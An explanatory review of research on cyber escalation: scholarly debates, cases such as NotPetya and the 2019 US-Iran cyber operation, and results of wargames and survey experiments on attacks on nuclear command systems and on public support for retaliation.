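# What wargames and survey experiments show about cyber escalation and AI

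## What cyber escalation is, and why past cases show little of it

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. States have run such operations since the 1980s, and dozens now have military units for them. Cyber escalation occurs when a cyber operation makes a conflict more intense or wider. The victim can respond with a larger cyber operation or with military force. Researchers have looked for escalation in past cases, in wargames where experts and officials play out an invented crisis, and in survey experiments on what the public would support. Most of this work concerns cyber operations in general. Whether its findings apply to operations that use AI is a newer question.

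For years many officials and scholars expected cyber conflict to escalate. President Joe Biden said in 2021 that if the United States ended up in a "real shooting war" with a major power, a cyber breach would be the cause. In January 2017 the heads of US intelligence and of Cyber Command told the Senate that a future crisis could escalate fast because both sides would have a reason to strike first. Erica and Shawn Lonergan, political scientists who served in the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, compare these warnings with the record in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). By their account, rivals with a long history of crises have had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of cyber incidents between them, and none led a state to respond with military force.

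Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who place themselves among the pessimists, accept in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that no state has answered another state's cyberattack with arms. The closest case is an Israeli strike on a Hamas hacking cell in 2019, but Hamas is not a state. Healey and Jervis add that Israel gave a warning, so the building was empty.

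NotPetya is the case where we would most expect escalation. In 2017 Russia released this destructive code, which spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, much of it to large companies such as Maersk, Merck and FedEx. It hurt some of the strongest cyber powers, which were old adversaries of Russia. In February 2018 seven allied governments publicly blamed Russia. The next month the US Treasury sanctioned a limited number of people for NotPetya, election interference and intrusions into the US power grid. Lonergan and Lonergan allow that there may also have been secret retaliation, but if so it had no visible effect on relations with Russia.

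### What counts as escalation

Researchers disagree about cyber escalation partly because they define it differently. For the Lonergans, a conflict escalates when at least one side believes it has crossed an important threshold, making war more likely or, if there is already a war, more severe. Neither a large number of incidents nor a series of small tit-for-tat replies meets that definition. Healey and Jervis also count a long-run rise in the intensity of conflict inside cyberspace, even if nobody can prove that one attack was a reply to another. They can therefore find escalation in a history where the Lonergans see little.

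Escalation can be deliberate or inadvertent. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn pictured deliberate escalation as a ladder, which a state climbs because it expects to be stronger than its opponent on each rung. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee or want the effect on its opponent. Typically it crosses a line that it cannot see but that matters a great deal to the other side. Few scholars now believe that states could escalate in cyberspace in the controlled way Kahn described, so the current debate is about inadvertent escalation.

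Accidental use, by contrast, is the firing of a weapon that no authorised leader chose to fire. It matters most for nuclear weapons. Leaders use nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to receive warning of an attack and to order or withhold the use of these weapons.

The Lonergans call a cyber operation offensive only if it has some effect on the target beyond giving the intruder access. Breaking into a network to read what is there counts as espionage, which states tacitly accept from one another.

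### Why cyber operations make poor tools of escalation

The Lonergans first gave their answer in a 2019 article, "Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation", which Erica Lonergan published under the name Borghard. The article traces the absence of escalation to four mechanisms, according to a notice from Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies. As Healey and Jervis summarise them, a capability may not be ready in a sudden crisis, its effects are uncertain and often small, using it has drawbacks such as exposing a weakness that the target can then close, and the victim has few suitable ways to respond with conventional force. The 2023 book starts instead from four features of cyber operations: secrecy and deniability, the demands of planning and carrying them out, the limits on the harm they do, and their tie to intelligence work. Most of this is the same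 argument in a new order, but the book gives a large part to secrecy, which is missing from Healey and Jervis's summary of the article.

When a crisis comes, a leader may have no useful cyber option ready, because a serious cyberattack takes long preparation. To shut down an opponent's air defences, for example, an attacker must learn what equipment and software the opponent uses, find a vulnerability (a weakness in the system), and get in. The attacker also needs an exploit, a means of attacking that weakness, and has to plant it without being noticed. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) uses Stuxnet to show how long this can take. Stuxnet, the code with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, needed months if not years of reconnaissance, and it would not have worked against centrifuges in North Korea. A state can build a missile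 at home and choose the target later, but it has to build much of a serious cyberattack inside the target, where a routine software update can undo the work overnight.

Even when an attacker has a cyberattack available, it can't guarantee the effects. Strategic effects are hard to produce and harder to time, and the damage is usually to data, which the victim can often restore. Cyberattacks are therefore a weak way to show an opponent that worse will follow.

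An attacker also risks losing a source of intelligence. The access a state needs to damage a network is often the same access it uses to spy on it, and an attack can help the target find that access. Leaders may well prefer to keep spying rather than attack.

Besides the attacker's difficulty in escalating by cyber means and reasons not to try, the victim has reasons for restraint. If the damage is modest and nobody has died, a bombing raid in reply looks out of proportion, and survey experiments have found that the public is reluctant to back one. Secrecy also helps, because it takes time to establish who was responsible, and a government that has kept an attack quiet is under less pressure at home to hit back. The Lonergans describe this as breathing room in which cooler heads can prevail.

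NotPetya supports only part of the Lonergans' argument. The attack worked and did enormous harm, so the attacker's difficulties cannot explain why the victims held back. Doubt about the culprit cannot explain it either, at least after February 2018. The remaining explanation is that the harm, though it came to $10 billion, was financial and spread over many companies in many countries. "Limited damage" in the Lonergans' argument therefore has to mean limited violence, and their explanation depends on the assumption that cyberattacks will continue to kill few people or none.

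### The US operation against Iran in June 2019

Lonergan and Lonergan draw on three kinds of case: dealings between the United States and its main rivals (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran), international crises in which cyber operations played a part, and plausible scenarios for cyber operations in a future war. The scenarios deserve less weight than the other two because they are reasoning about what states might do rather than a record of what states did.

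The best-known of the crises took place in the Gulf in June 2019. Erica Lonergan describes it in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, written during a later confrontation in early 2024. Attacks on oil tankers, which she attributes to Iran, had already raised tensions, and Iran was days from breaking the 2015 nuclear deal's limits on uranium enrichment. On June 20 it shot down a US surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved air strikes in return and then cancelled them, saying a general had told him 150 people would die. Soon afterwards, news reports said the United States had carried out a cyberattack on a database Iran used to target tankers. Washington never formally claimed the operation, but unnamed senior officials told reporters that it would "impose costs". According to Healey and Jervis, Trump correctly expected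 that Iran would not respond violently.

Lonergan sees this as an accommodative signal, meaning one that combines resolve with reassurance. She and Shawn Lonergan set out the idea in a 2022 article in *Security Studies*. The president could say that he had acted against Iran itself. But the operation killed nobody, and most Iranians could not see it, so Iran's leaders could absorb it without looking weak. On this account, cyberattacks are rather good for ending a quarrel because of the same features that make them useless for frightening an opponent.

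The case fits the theory, but it does not show that the cyber operation reduced tensions. Trump had called off the strike because of the likely deaths. Iran had been holding back too. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Iran standoff* reported Iran's statement that, when it shot down the drone, it also had a US plane with 35 people aboard in its sights and did not fire on it. Trump said he appreciated this, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo offered talks with no preconditions. Two governments that badly wanted to avoid a war might have avoided one without the cyber operation. The calm also did not last. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq.

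Even so, the United States attacked an Iranian system during a dangerous standoff, its officials told the press, and no violent reply followed. This is some evidence against the view that cyberattacks in a crisis are bound to provoke one.

The 2024 confrontation, however, shows a limit to using cyberattacks in place of air strikes. After militants backed by Iran killed three American service members with a drone, the Biden administration bombed targets linked to Iran over several days and reportedly ran cyber operations against Iran as well. Lonergan attributes the difference to the higher stakes, since the United States had lost only a drone in the earlier case.

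### The exception for nuclear command systems

The Lonergans expect cyber operations to be more dangerous once a war has begun, because a cyberattack on military computers then affects weapons that both sides are using or about to use. The direct damage may be small and temporary, but the victim loses confidence in forces that can do very great damage, from fighter jets to nuclear missiles.

The worst case is an intrusion into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A government at war that finds foreign code in the network that carries orders to its missile forces cannot tell whether those orders will get through. It might put its forces on higher alert, pass authority to lower commanders, or start to think about firing while it still can, although the intruder may only have wanted to gather intelligence. Lonergan and Lonergan think such an intrusion could lead to inadvertent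 escalation under a narrow set of conditions, with consequences bad enough to deserve priority. They want governments to be more open about these operations and to repair the weaknesses in their own systems. Even here, they think some features of cyber operations make the danger smaller than it would be with an equivalent attack by other means. Wargames have put players in a position much like this government's.

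### Would a serious crisis be different?

States have used cyber operations constantly for decades without a war. Escalation could still happen, but the Lonergans make a decent case that this record is real evidence against it. The lack of a nuclear war is weaker evidence, because neither superpower used its nuclear weapons against the other and so there was never a test of what would follow. Some historians still think the world got through the Cold War by luck. Erica Lonergan (2022), in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, adds the example of the war in Ukraine, where cyberattacks played a negligible part in the first weeks.

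This evidence has a limit, which Michael Fischerkeller points out in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (2022). None of those decades contained a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers in which either side used cyber operations. By a militarised crisis he means a dispute over something important, with a raised chance of war and little time to decide. He has in mind a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. In such a crisis, he argues, states have few shared understandings about which cyber operations are acceptable, so one side may unknowingly do something the other considers unacceptable. An operation may also have effects that the people who ordered it never intended, such as spreading from a military network to a civilian one, or bringing down a regional power grid when the target was a local one. The victim might accept in calm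 times that this was a mistake, but in a crisis it will suspect that the harm was deliberate.

In *Assumptions and hypotheticals*, Gambrill and Schroeder (2022) asked both Fischerkeller and Erica Lonergan about cyber escalation. Fischerkeller granted that cyber operations do not escalate in everyday competition, but said there was no evidence for extending this to crises. Lonergan replied that wargames, statistics, surveys and case studies had all found little sign that cyber operations cause escalation, and that their ambiguity can make a crisis easier to de-escalate. That is a fair answer to people who think cyberspace is dangerous in general, but it does not really answer Fischerkeller, since the crisis that the Lonergans' side can best describe was with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. The wargames do not settle the disagreement either. Fischerkeller cites some of them in support of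 his own view, because the players held back from cyberattacks for fear of escalation.

Healey and Jervis try to explain when each side is right. They argue that in relatively peaceful times, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a less threatening option than bombing, and push a dispute back towards where it started. In an acute crisis the effect reverses, because there are more chances for provocation and error, and each move makes a bigger countermove more likely. Healey and Jervis accept the Lonergans' reading of the past and doubt only that the future will resemble it, because relations between the great powers have been fairly mild since 1991.

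Healey and Jervis also think the pressure is building. The US military had no central cyber force in 1988, 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Incidents grew more serious over the same period. Healey and Jervis argue that hackers have become bolder, and that the trend doesn't just reflect the spread of computers. Their evidence is the US elections. Chinese hackers, and possibly Russian ones, got into the presidential campaigns of 2008 and quietly collected intelligence. In 2016 Russian hackers used techniques no more advanced than those of 1998, but they released the emails to influence the vote.

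That is a good argument that states take more risks than they used to, but a weaker one that war is nearer, and by the Lonergans' definition none of it is escalation. The claim about acute crises matters most, and it is mostly deduction. The Iran case doesn't help to decide it, because both theories predict what happened in June 2019. Healey and Jervis count it as an example of the pressure valve, which they think also works when everyone involved strongly wants to limit the conflict. The Lonergans count it as a crisis that a cyber operation helped to calm.

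Buchanan and Cunningham describe a more specific way that cyber operations could lead to escalation. A serious cyberattack needs so much preparation inside the target's network that a state wanting the option in wartime has to break in during peacetime. To the defender, that break-in looks just like espionage. In a crisis, such as one after a collision between an American and a Chinese aircraft, both sides would search their networks harder than usual and find more intruders. A government might strike first because it correctly concludes that an intruder is preparing an attack, or because it mistakes an ordinary spy for a saboteur. It would have little reason to believe the intruder's assurances.

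None of this makes a strike inevitable. The government could decide that the threat is a bluff, or that it is real but not worth a war. To assess the risk of escalation, Buchanan and Cunningham studied US and Chinese official statements, military writings and procedures. US policymakers recognised that an opponent could mistake spying for preparation for an attack, although recent changes in US strategy may have made that mistake more likely. Chinese writers knew that the two are hard to tell apart, but did not discuss how this could escalate a crisis. The two countries had no crisis hotline for cyberspace. Buchanan and Cunningham call their findings tentative, and admit that someone could read the same evidence as showing no special risk.

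The worry is still a serious one for the Lonergans, because it starts from a fact they rely on, which is that cyberattacks take long preparation. They argue that a state will therefore seldom have a good cyberattack ready when a crisis breaks out. But long preparation is also why intruders are already in military networks when the crisis begins. The Lonergans' distinction between espionage and attack is easy to apply afterwards, but a defender in the middle of a crisis does not know what the intruder will do next. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since they built their cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so there was no case to show how a government would decide.

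## What players did in wargames

A traditional wargame has few players and an umpire who decides what happens next, and it is hard to repeat under the same conditions. In an experimental wargame, researchers run the same crisis many times, change one or more facts between groups, and compare the groups' decisions.

*Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* (Letchford, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, explains why researchers run wargames. Records of past conflicts are few and possibly biased, and they mostly show outcomes rather than how leaders reached their decisions. There is no public set of past cyberattacks on nuclear command systems (NC3), and a government that had made or suffered one would keep it secret. A wargame can't show whether such an attack would work, but it can show how people behave when they believe it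 would. Unlike most surveys, it also gives them hours to think and other people to argue with.

### Six games at the Naval War College

The early evidence comes from games that were not experiments. In *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, Schneider reviewed six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In each game, 150 to 200 US officials and experts could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. The adversary, the players, the intensity of the crisis and the cyber options changed from game to game.

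Players' use of cyber operations hardly changed. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had already done damage. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack. They repeatedly said they feared escalation, even that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

The US team did not respond to the cyberattacks it suffered in any of the six games. Some of these attacks were huge, and the most severe had what Schneider calls "nuclear effects in allied countries". The players knew who had attacked them, so doubt about the culprit can't explain their restraint.

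The players feared that their own cyberattacks would provoke a violent reply, but they did not reply when they were the victims. If foreign leaders would react as these Americans did, the fear was exaggerated, but a game with only American officials can't show how foreign leaders would react.

Some of Schneider's possible explanations would apply to more countries than others. The United States may hold back because its own networks are exposed and it can use its overwhelming conventional forces instead. Its officials may also have come to think of cyber weapons as similar to nuclear weapons, partly through the influence of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Neither explanation would apply to every country. But Schneider also suggests that an attack on a network doesn't provoke the gut reaction that a physical attack does, which should be true of people anywhere. In The Record's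 interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, she adds that victims have to work out whether a failure was an attack or an accident, which gives them emotional distance.

In the sixth game, the leader of the US team took big risks. The team used cyberattacks early, against domestic and military targets, and followed them with a large conventional offensive. One person's temperament was apparently enough to break the pattern, which is a reason not to rely too much on the other five games.

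Players were also cautious in other researchers' games. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reported that players turned to military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* (Fischerkeller, 2021) describes a game by Benjamin Jensen and David Banks about a crisis between the United States and China. An umpire rolled a die to decide whether each action succeeded. Over eight games, both sides were less aggressive than expected.

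Fischerkeller objects to how some scholars use such results. In a study by Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, participants first said whether they wanted to calm the crisis, respond in proportion or escalate. They then chose from options that the researchers had already labelled with the same three categories. Participants who wanted to calm the crisis tended to pick the cyber options labelled as calming. Their choices show what they preferred, but not whether an opponent would have found the operation calming. The objection holds for most of the games in this section.

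### The International Crisis Wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) reports results from the International Crisis Wargame, the largest experiment on cyber operations and nuclear weapons. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players took part in 115 teams. Sessions took place at American universities and military colleges, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Facilitators followed a script to keep the sessions consistent, and the script is included in the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Wargame Series*.

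Four to six players formed the cabinet of "Our State", whose neighbour, "Other State", is equally strong. Both have nuclear weapons. In scenario 1, Other State stirs up an uprising in Our State's Gray Region, declares the region its own, and threatens to use any means to keep it, including nuclear weapons. In scenario 2, Other State has invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and is considering using them first.

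Each team wrote a plan for each scenario and chose from a list of 16 actions. Each player then filled in a survey about their reasons. The teams had no live opponent and no umpire, so they never found out what their plans would have led to. Scenario 2 began the same way whatever a team had done in scenario 1.

The groups differed only in the information about NC3 they received in two handouts. In the first, some teams read that they had an exploit against Other State's system with "a high probability of success" that would cut off its ability to launch nuclear attacks for an undetermined time. The exploit was fairly covert, though Other State might trace it in the long run, and nobody knew how long the access would last. In the second, some teams read that Other State had such an exploit against their own system, described in almost the same words, and that it was unclear how to fix the vulnerability.

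Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither to test three predictions. Teams with a vulnerability might fire early because they feared losing control of their weapons, or their uncertainty might make them cautious. The third prediction was that the danger might come from teams with an exploit, because they would be too sure of it.

In scenario 1, no team used nuclear weapons, and most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive moves. In scenario 2, 85% of teams chose air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9% used nuclear weapons.

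| Group | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Attacked NC3 by cyber means, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | a little over 30% (with the group below) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | a little over 30% (with the group above) | 0% |

The exploit, then, went with more nuclear alerts and with all of the nuclear use. The vulnerability did not.

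### How few teams used nuclear weapons

The percentages for nuclear use each represent only a few teams. Twenty teams played only scenario 1, which leaves a little over 95 for scenario 2, or about 24 in each group. So 21% is about five teams and 11% is about three.

Eight teams chose nuclear weapons, which is enough to take seriously the difference between having the exploit and not having it. About half of all teams had the exploit. If it made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that half is about 1 in 250, the same as getting eight heads in a row. But eight teams are too few to show that the exploit is more dangerous without a vulnerability than with one. If one of the five teams with only the exploit had decided against nuclear weapons and one more team with both cards had decided to use them, the two rates would have been nearly equal.

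### From the exploit to counterforce

A counterforce attack is meant to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. Schneider and colleagues counted 43 teams that discussed one in their written plans for scenario 2. Of these, 39 planned to use the cyber exploit, 20 of them alone and 19 in combination with other means such as air strikes. The remaining four teams planned physical attacks, and none of them had received the exploit.

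This result is less striking than it looks because a cyberattack meant to stop an opponent's nuclear launches is itself a counterforce attack, so the first 20 teams were bound to include one. The 23 teams that planned physical attacks on nuclear forces are more informative. Of these, 19 (83%) also used the exploit, while roughly 60% of all teams used it in scenario 2, based on the table's percentages. There seems to be a link, but we can't tell from these counts which decision came first. A team that already wanted to disarm Other State would naturally have used the exploit too.

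Schneider and colleagues also report that teams with only the exploit were more likely to choose air or naval strikes on nuclear forces. This is better evidence that the exploit encouraged the strikes, because the exploit was assigned at random.

The exploit only temporarily stops Other State from launching its missiles, and the attacker could lose access at any time. A team that wants to benefit has to destroy the missiles before Other State regains control of them. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay described this incentive in 2017 as a "cyber commitment problem". One team in the game planned to "employ NC3 cyber attack, use conventional attacks to destroy Other Country's nuclear weapons", and then retake its territory. Schneider and colleagues see a risk of inadvertent nuclear use here, because an attacker who wants only to prevent a nuclear strike may provoke one.

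They attribute the popularity of the exploit to overconfidence. I think the 82% and 92% are weak evidence for that, because these teams had read that the exploit would probably work and could reasonably believe it. Better evidence is that almost a third of the teams without the exploit put one in their plans, though they had read that they had no access to Other State's NC3. Some may have forgotten the handout, but others made the attack the centre of their strategy. Teams also trusted the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability, although the two were described in nearly identical words. Several planned to patch a weakness that they had no way of locating.

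### What vulnerable teams did

The vulnerability mostly made players more careful. Among players with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% in scenario 1 and 48% in scenario 2 said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. One player decided against firing because they "thought NC3 might be compromised". In their plans, no team cited fear about the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

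This counts against the worry, which the Lonergans share in a limited form, that a government with a compromised NC3 will launch nuclear weapons while it still can. The players knew that Other State could attack their NC3, but the game did not test the worst case, in which they discover in the middle of a war that an attack has begun and that they have minutes to respond.

Some teams with a vulnerability made a different dangerous choice by predelegating, which means giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. This can preserve the threat of retaliation even if an opponent cuts the link between the leaders and the missiles. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. Other teams preferred automation, including one that wanted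 to emphasise "dead hand" orders, which would carry out retaliation even if the leaders could no longer give the command.

Such plans may well deter an attack on NC3, but they increase the risk of accidental nuclear use. Under the first team's plan, a commander who mistook a network failure for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues quote several of these plans but don't count them, so we don't know how common they were.

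### Why these players were readier to use cyber weapons

The Naval War College players had mostly waited until after conventional strikes to launch cyberattacks. In the International Crisis Wargame, 45% of the teams that had only the exploit used it in scenario 1, before any invasion, and most used it in scenario 2.

The most likely reason is that the exploit would probably work, was hard to trace, and could prevent a nuclear attack on the player's own country. An ordinary cyberattack offers much less. Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose such a strong exploit, reasoning that if it didn't change players' behaviour, weaker ones wouldn't either. They say a real exploit this strong is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised NC3 with few backups. Because the exploit did change players' behaviour, the game shows what might happen with a nearly ideal weapon but leaves open what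 a realistic one would do.

The balance of forces was also different. Schneider had suggested that American players held back because their country had stronger conventional forces to fall back on. Our State had no such advantage, and only the exploit set it apart from its opponent. Many players also described the exploit as a "less escalatory option" because it was covert. The earlier players had said nearly the opposite about cyberattacks.

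Timing explains part of the contrast. Scenario 2 starts after an invasion, and the earlier players also used cyberattacks once fighting had started. In scenario 1, teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit only about half as often as teams with the exploit alone. Fear of a cyberattack in return apparently restrained some of them in scenario 1 but no longer did in scenario 2.

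*A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022) looked at cyber operations in general in the same series of games and found that they had little influence on the overall violence of the crises. Before war, players used them mainly to shape the public story alongside diplomacy, and once war began, to support military operations. The two papers are compatible if the danger lies in attacks on NC3 and the plans that players build around them, rather than in cyber operations in general.

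### Threats in Tantalus

None of these games could show whether a threat of retaliation prevents a cyberattack. When a government makes a threat and no attack follows, an observer can't tell whether the threat worked or the opponent never planned to attack. Researchers at Sandia and the University of California, Berkeley, designed a game called Tantalus to solve this problem. Players compete for victory points, and according to Sandia Lab News (2024) several can win, or none. Each player chooses an action and then sees the other players' threats. Anyone whose chosen action is covered by a threat can change it before it takes effect, so the researchers can see what that player would have done without the threat.

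*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional attack. Yet players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack than a conventional one, as if they considered cyberattacks inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that threats can deter cyberattacks and that governments are neglecting them.

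That conclusion may be premature, because in Tantalus every threat arrives after a player has made a plan and before the player acts on it. Real governments rarely know when a cyberattack is being prepared, and a real attacker may hope to stay hidden. Still, the result is evidence against the common view that cyberattacks are a special case that threats cannot deter. The players' silence also fits the Naval War College games, in which officials did not respond even after suffering cyberattacks.

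Cyber threats changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats did. Players may also hesitate to make cyber threats, since a threat can reveal the capability behind it. Preliminary results in *Wargames as Data* (2023), from the same project, suggested this.

### When a cyberattack kills people

NotPetya caused financial losses rather than deaths. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, designed three games around a large and deadly cyberattack on the United States. It wanted to learn whether deaths would push US policymakers towards stronger responses, even military force (Harding, 2025, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*).

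Harding and colleagues' main finding was that policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. CSIS's *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity* adds that the participants lacked a shared view of what counts as an act of war or a proportional response. This makes it harder to assume that past restraint would survive the first cyberattack with many victims, because officials would be working out the rules during the crisis, but it does not mean that deaths would lead to war.

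### What a game cannot reproduce

Effects are harder to predict in cyber wargames than in other wargames. Designers know the range of a missile and roughly how often it hits, but they can't predict what malware will do in the same way. Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter, who was one of the designers of the International Crisis Wargame, discuss this problem in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021). Companies and secret government programmes each hold some of the relevant data, and there is no agreed set of figures. The networks also change quickly. The financial sector moved much of its work to cloud computing between the 2017 and 2019 runs of a Naval War College game on critical infrastructure.

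Designers therefore have to make up the effects of cyber weapons, and Kollars and Schechter warn that a wrong guess can give players too much or too little confidence in them. This is especially a problem for the International Crisis Wargame, because its main result depends on how players reacted to a "high probability of success". Schneider and colleagues want future games to vary the description of the exploit. Until someone does, we don't know how many teams would still attack NC3 if the chance of success were, say, one in three.

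Who plays may matter less than one would expect. In her interview with The Record, Schneider says that cyber experts and nuclear experts handled the crises very similarly and differed mainly in the details. But even experts know that nobody will die in a game. Booth and Reddie reply that, to some extent, "the alternative to wargaming data is no data at all". This is a good reason to run the games, but it doesn't make players choose more like a real cabinet would.

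The lack of an opponent is a more serious problem for questions about escalation, which depends on what the other side does next. Schneider and colleagues left out an opponent so they could compare teams directly, and they note that many plans included "if-then" steps for Other State's possible replies. But when most teams with the exploit attacked Other State's nuclear command system in scenario 2, nobody was playing the government that would have had to respond.

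## What survey experiments found about support for retaliation

Most of the wargames tested how people use cyber operations, while survey experiments mostly measure how people say they would respond to a cyberattack. Researchers write several versions of an invented attack that differ in one or two facts, and each respondent reads one version picked at random. Random assignment should make the groups much alike in age, politics and temperament, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in the answers to the facts that were changed. The method is cheap enough to reach thousands of people, but each person answers alone and within minutes.

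### The firebreak experiment

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who also reviewed the Naval War College games, published the best-known experiment in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2019. They tested whether people judge an attack by its effects or by the means used. If people judge by effects, a thousand deaths call for the same response whether malware or a missile caused them. If they judge by means, they react to the kind of weapon, regardless of the damage.

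Kreps and Schneider recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* lists nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and caused economic losses, deaths or nuclear fallout. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Kreps and Schneider report that when the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55% to a conventional attack and 62% to a nuclear one.

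In this debate, a firebreak is a threshold between kinds of weapon that people hesitate to cross even when the damage is the same. The result suggests a firebreak because support for retaliatory bombing was lower after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack that caused comparable deaths.

This is a low barrier, though, because two in five Americans still supported bombing a country after such a cyberattack. Support was only 55% even after the conventional attack, so it was about a quarter lower when the attack was cyber.

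Kreps and Schneider report that the difference between cyber and physical attacks was statistically significant. The individual percentages are less certain. If the nine groups were equal in size, each had about 120 people, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 42% and 55% about one time in 25. The gap between 55% and 62% could easily be chance.

Kreps and Schneider had in mind rumours in Washington that the Trump administration was about to threaten nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They concluded that Americans would find such retaliation excessive, which would make the threat hard to believe. According to Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, many respondents would not endorse even a digital response to a cyberattack that did as much damage as an airstrike.

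Kreps and Schneider offer several explanations, and how long the restraint would last depends on which is right. Respondents may have been unable to picture a cyberattack that kills thousands, in which case the first such attack could end the restraint. They may have assumed that nobody could be sure who did it, in which case the restraint would last only as long as the doubt. A third possibility, the only one that would make the firebreak durable, is that a cyberattack is less frightening because there are no bombs and the victims die days later when the power or water fails.

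### Whether deaths close the gap

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, made the attack easier to picture by showing people fake breaking-news reports with the logos of real broadcasters. They tested the reports on 180 people in a pilot and 1,848 in the main experiment, which covered the United States, Britain and Israel. In the deadly version, terrorists derailed a train, killing seven passengers and injuring ten. In the other version, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. In both versions, the terrorists used either a cyberattack or a conventional one. Viewers then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes on the attacker's military or civilian targets.

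| Average support for retaliation (1 to 6) | Conventional attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Seven deaths | 3.42 | 3.26 |
| Theft, no deaths | 3.23 | 3.02 |

Shandler and colleagues conclude that there is a lethality threshold, meaning that people are more forgiving of a cyberattack than of a conventional attack, but only until it kills someone. In the table, however, the gap is nearly the same without deaths (0.21 points) as with them (0.16). The gap with deaths narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.079), and Shandler and colleagues treat it as no gap.

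A simpler reading is that the type of attack and the deaths mattered about equally. When Shandler and colleagues pooled the groups, support for retaliation was 0.19 points lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack, and 0.21 points lower when no one died. On this reading, the experiment supports Kreps and Schneider, though the effect is small on a six-point scale.

The country results complicate this. In Britain and Israel, a deadly cyberattack drew about 0.28 points less support for retaliation than a deadly conventional attack. The American sample showed no such gap, although Kreps and Schneider found one among Americans. One possible reason is that the attack killed seven people instead of thousands. Another is that the score averages support for cyber strikes and missile strikes. A respondent who wants a cyber strike can get the same score as one who wants a missile strike,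 so the score can't show a firebreak between the two.

Shandler and colleagues also found that anger explained the link between the attack and support for retaliation better than anxiety or a sense of threat did. The four reports ranked in the same order on anger as on support for retaliation, with the cyber theft lowest on both. This fits Schneider's suggestion about gut reactions.

The control group, which watched no report, was the least angry, but its support for retaliation was 3.33, higher than in three of the other four groups. In a follow-up with 737 people, Shandler and colleagues found that control respondents had imagined an attack with many deaths. People can evidently favour retaliation without being angry at the time, and they fill gaps in a scenario with their own assumptions.

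### Doubt about the attacker

Such assumptions could also explain Kreps and Schneider's result. Respondents may have read "cyberattack," assumed that the attacker's identity was uncertain, and reacted to that uncertainty. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, tested this by varying the means of an attack, its effects, how certain the government was about the attacker, and how long it took to identify them.

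In survey experiments, covertness, meaning uncertain or slow attribution, had the largest effect on public support for retaliation. It lowered support after cyberattacks and after equally covert physical attacks. The scale of the damage made no clear difference, since support was high in any case.

This is the most serious challenge to the firebreak. If Hedgecock and Sukin are right, much of the restraint comes from the slow, uncertain attribution that usually follows a cyberattack, and it would weaken whenever a government could name the attacker quickly and with confidence. Their result also helps explain the muted response to NotPetya, which governments took months to blame on Russia.

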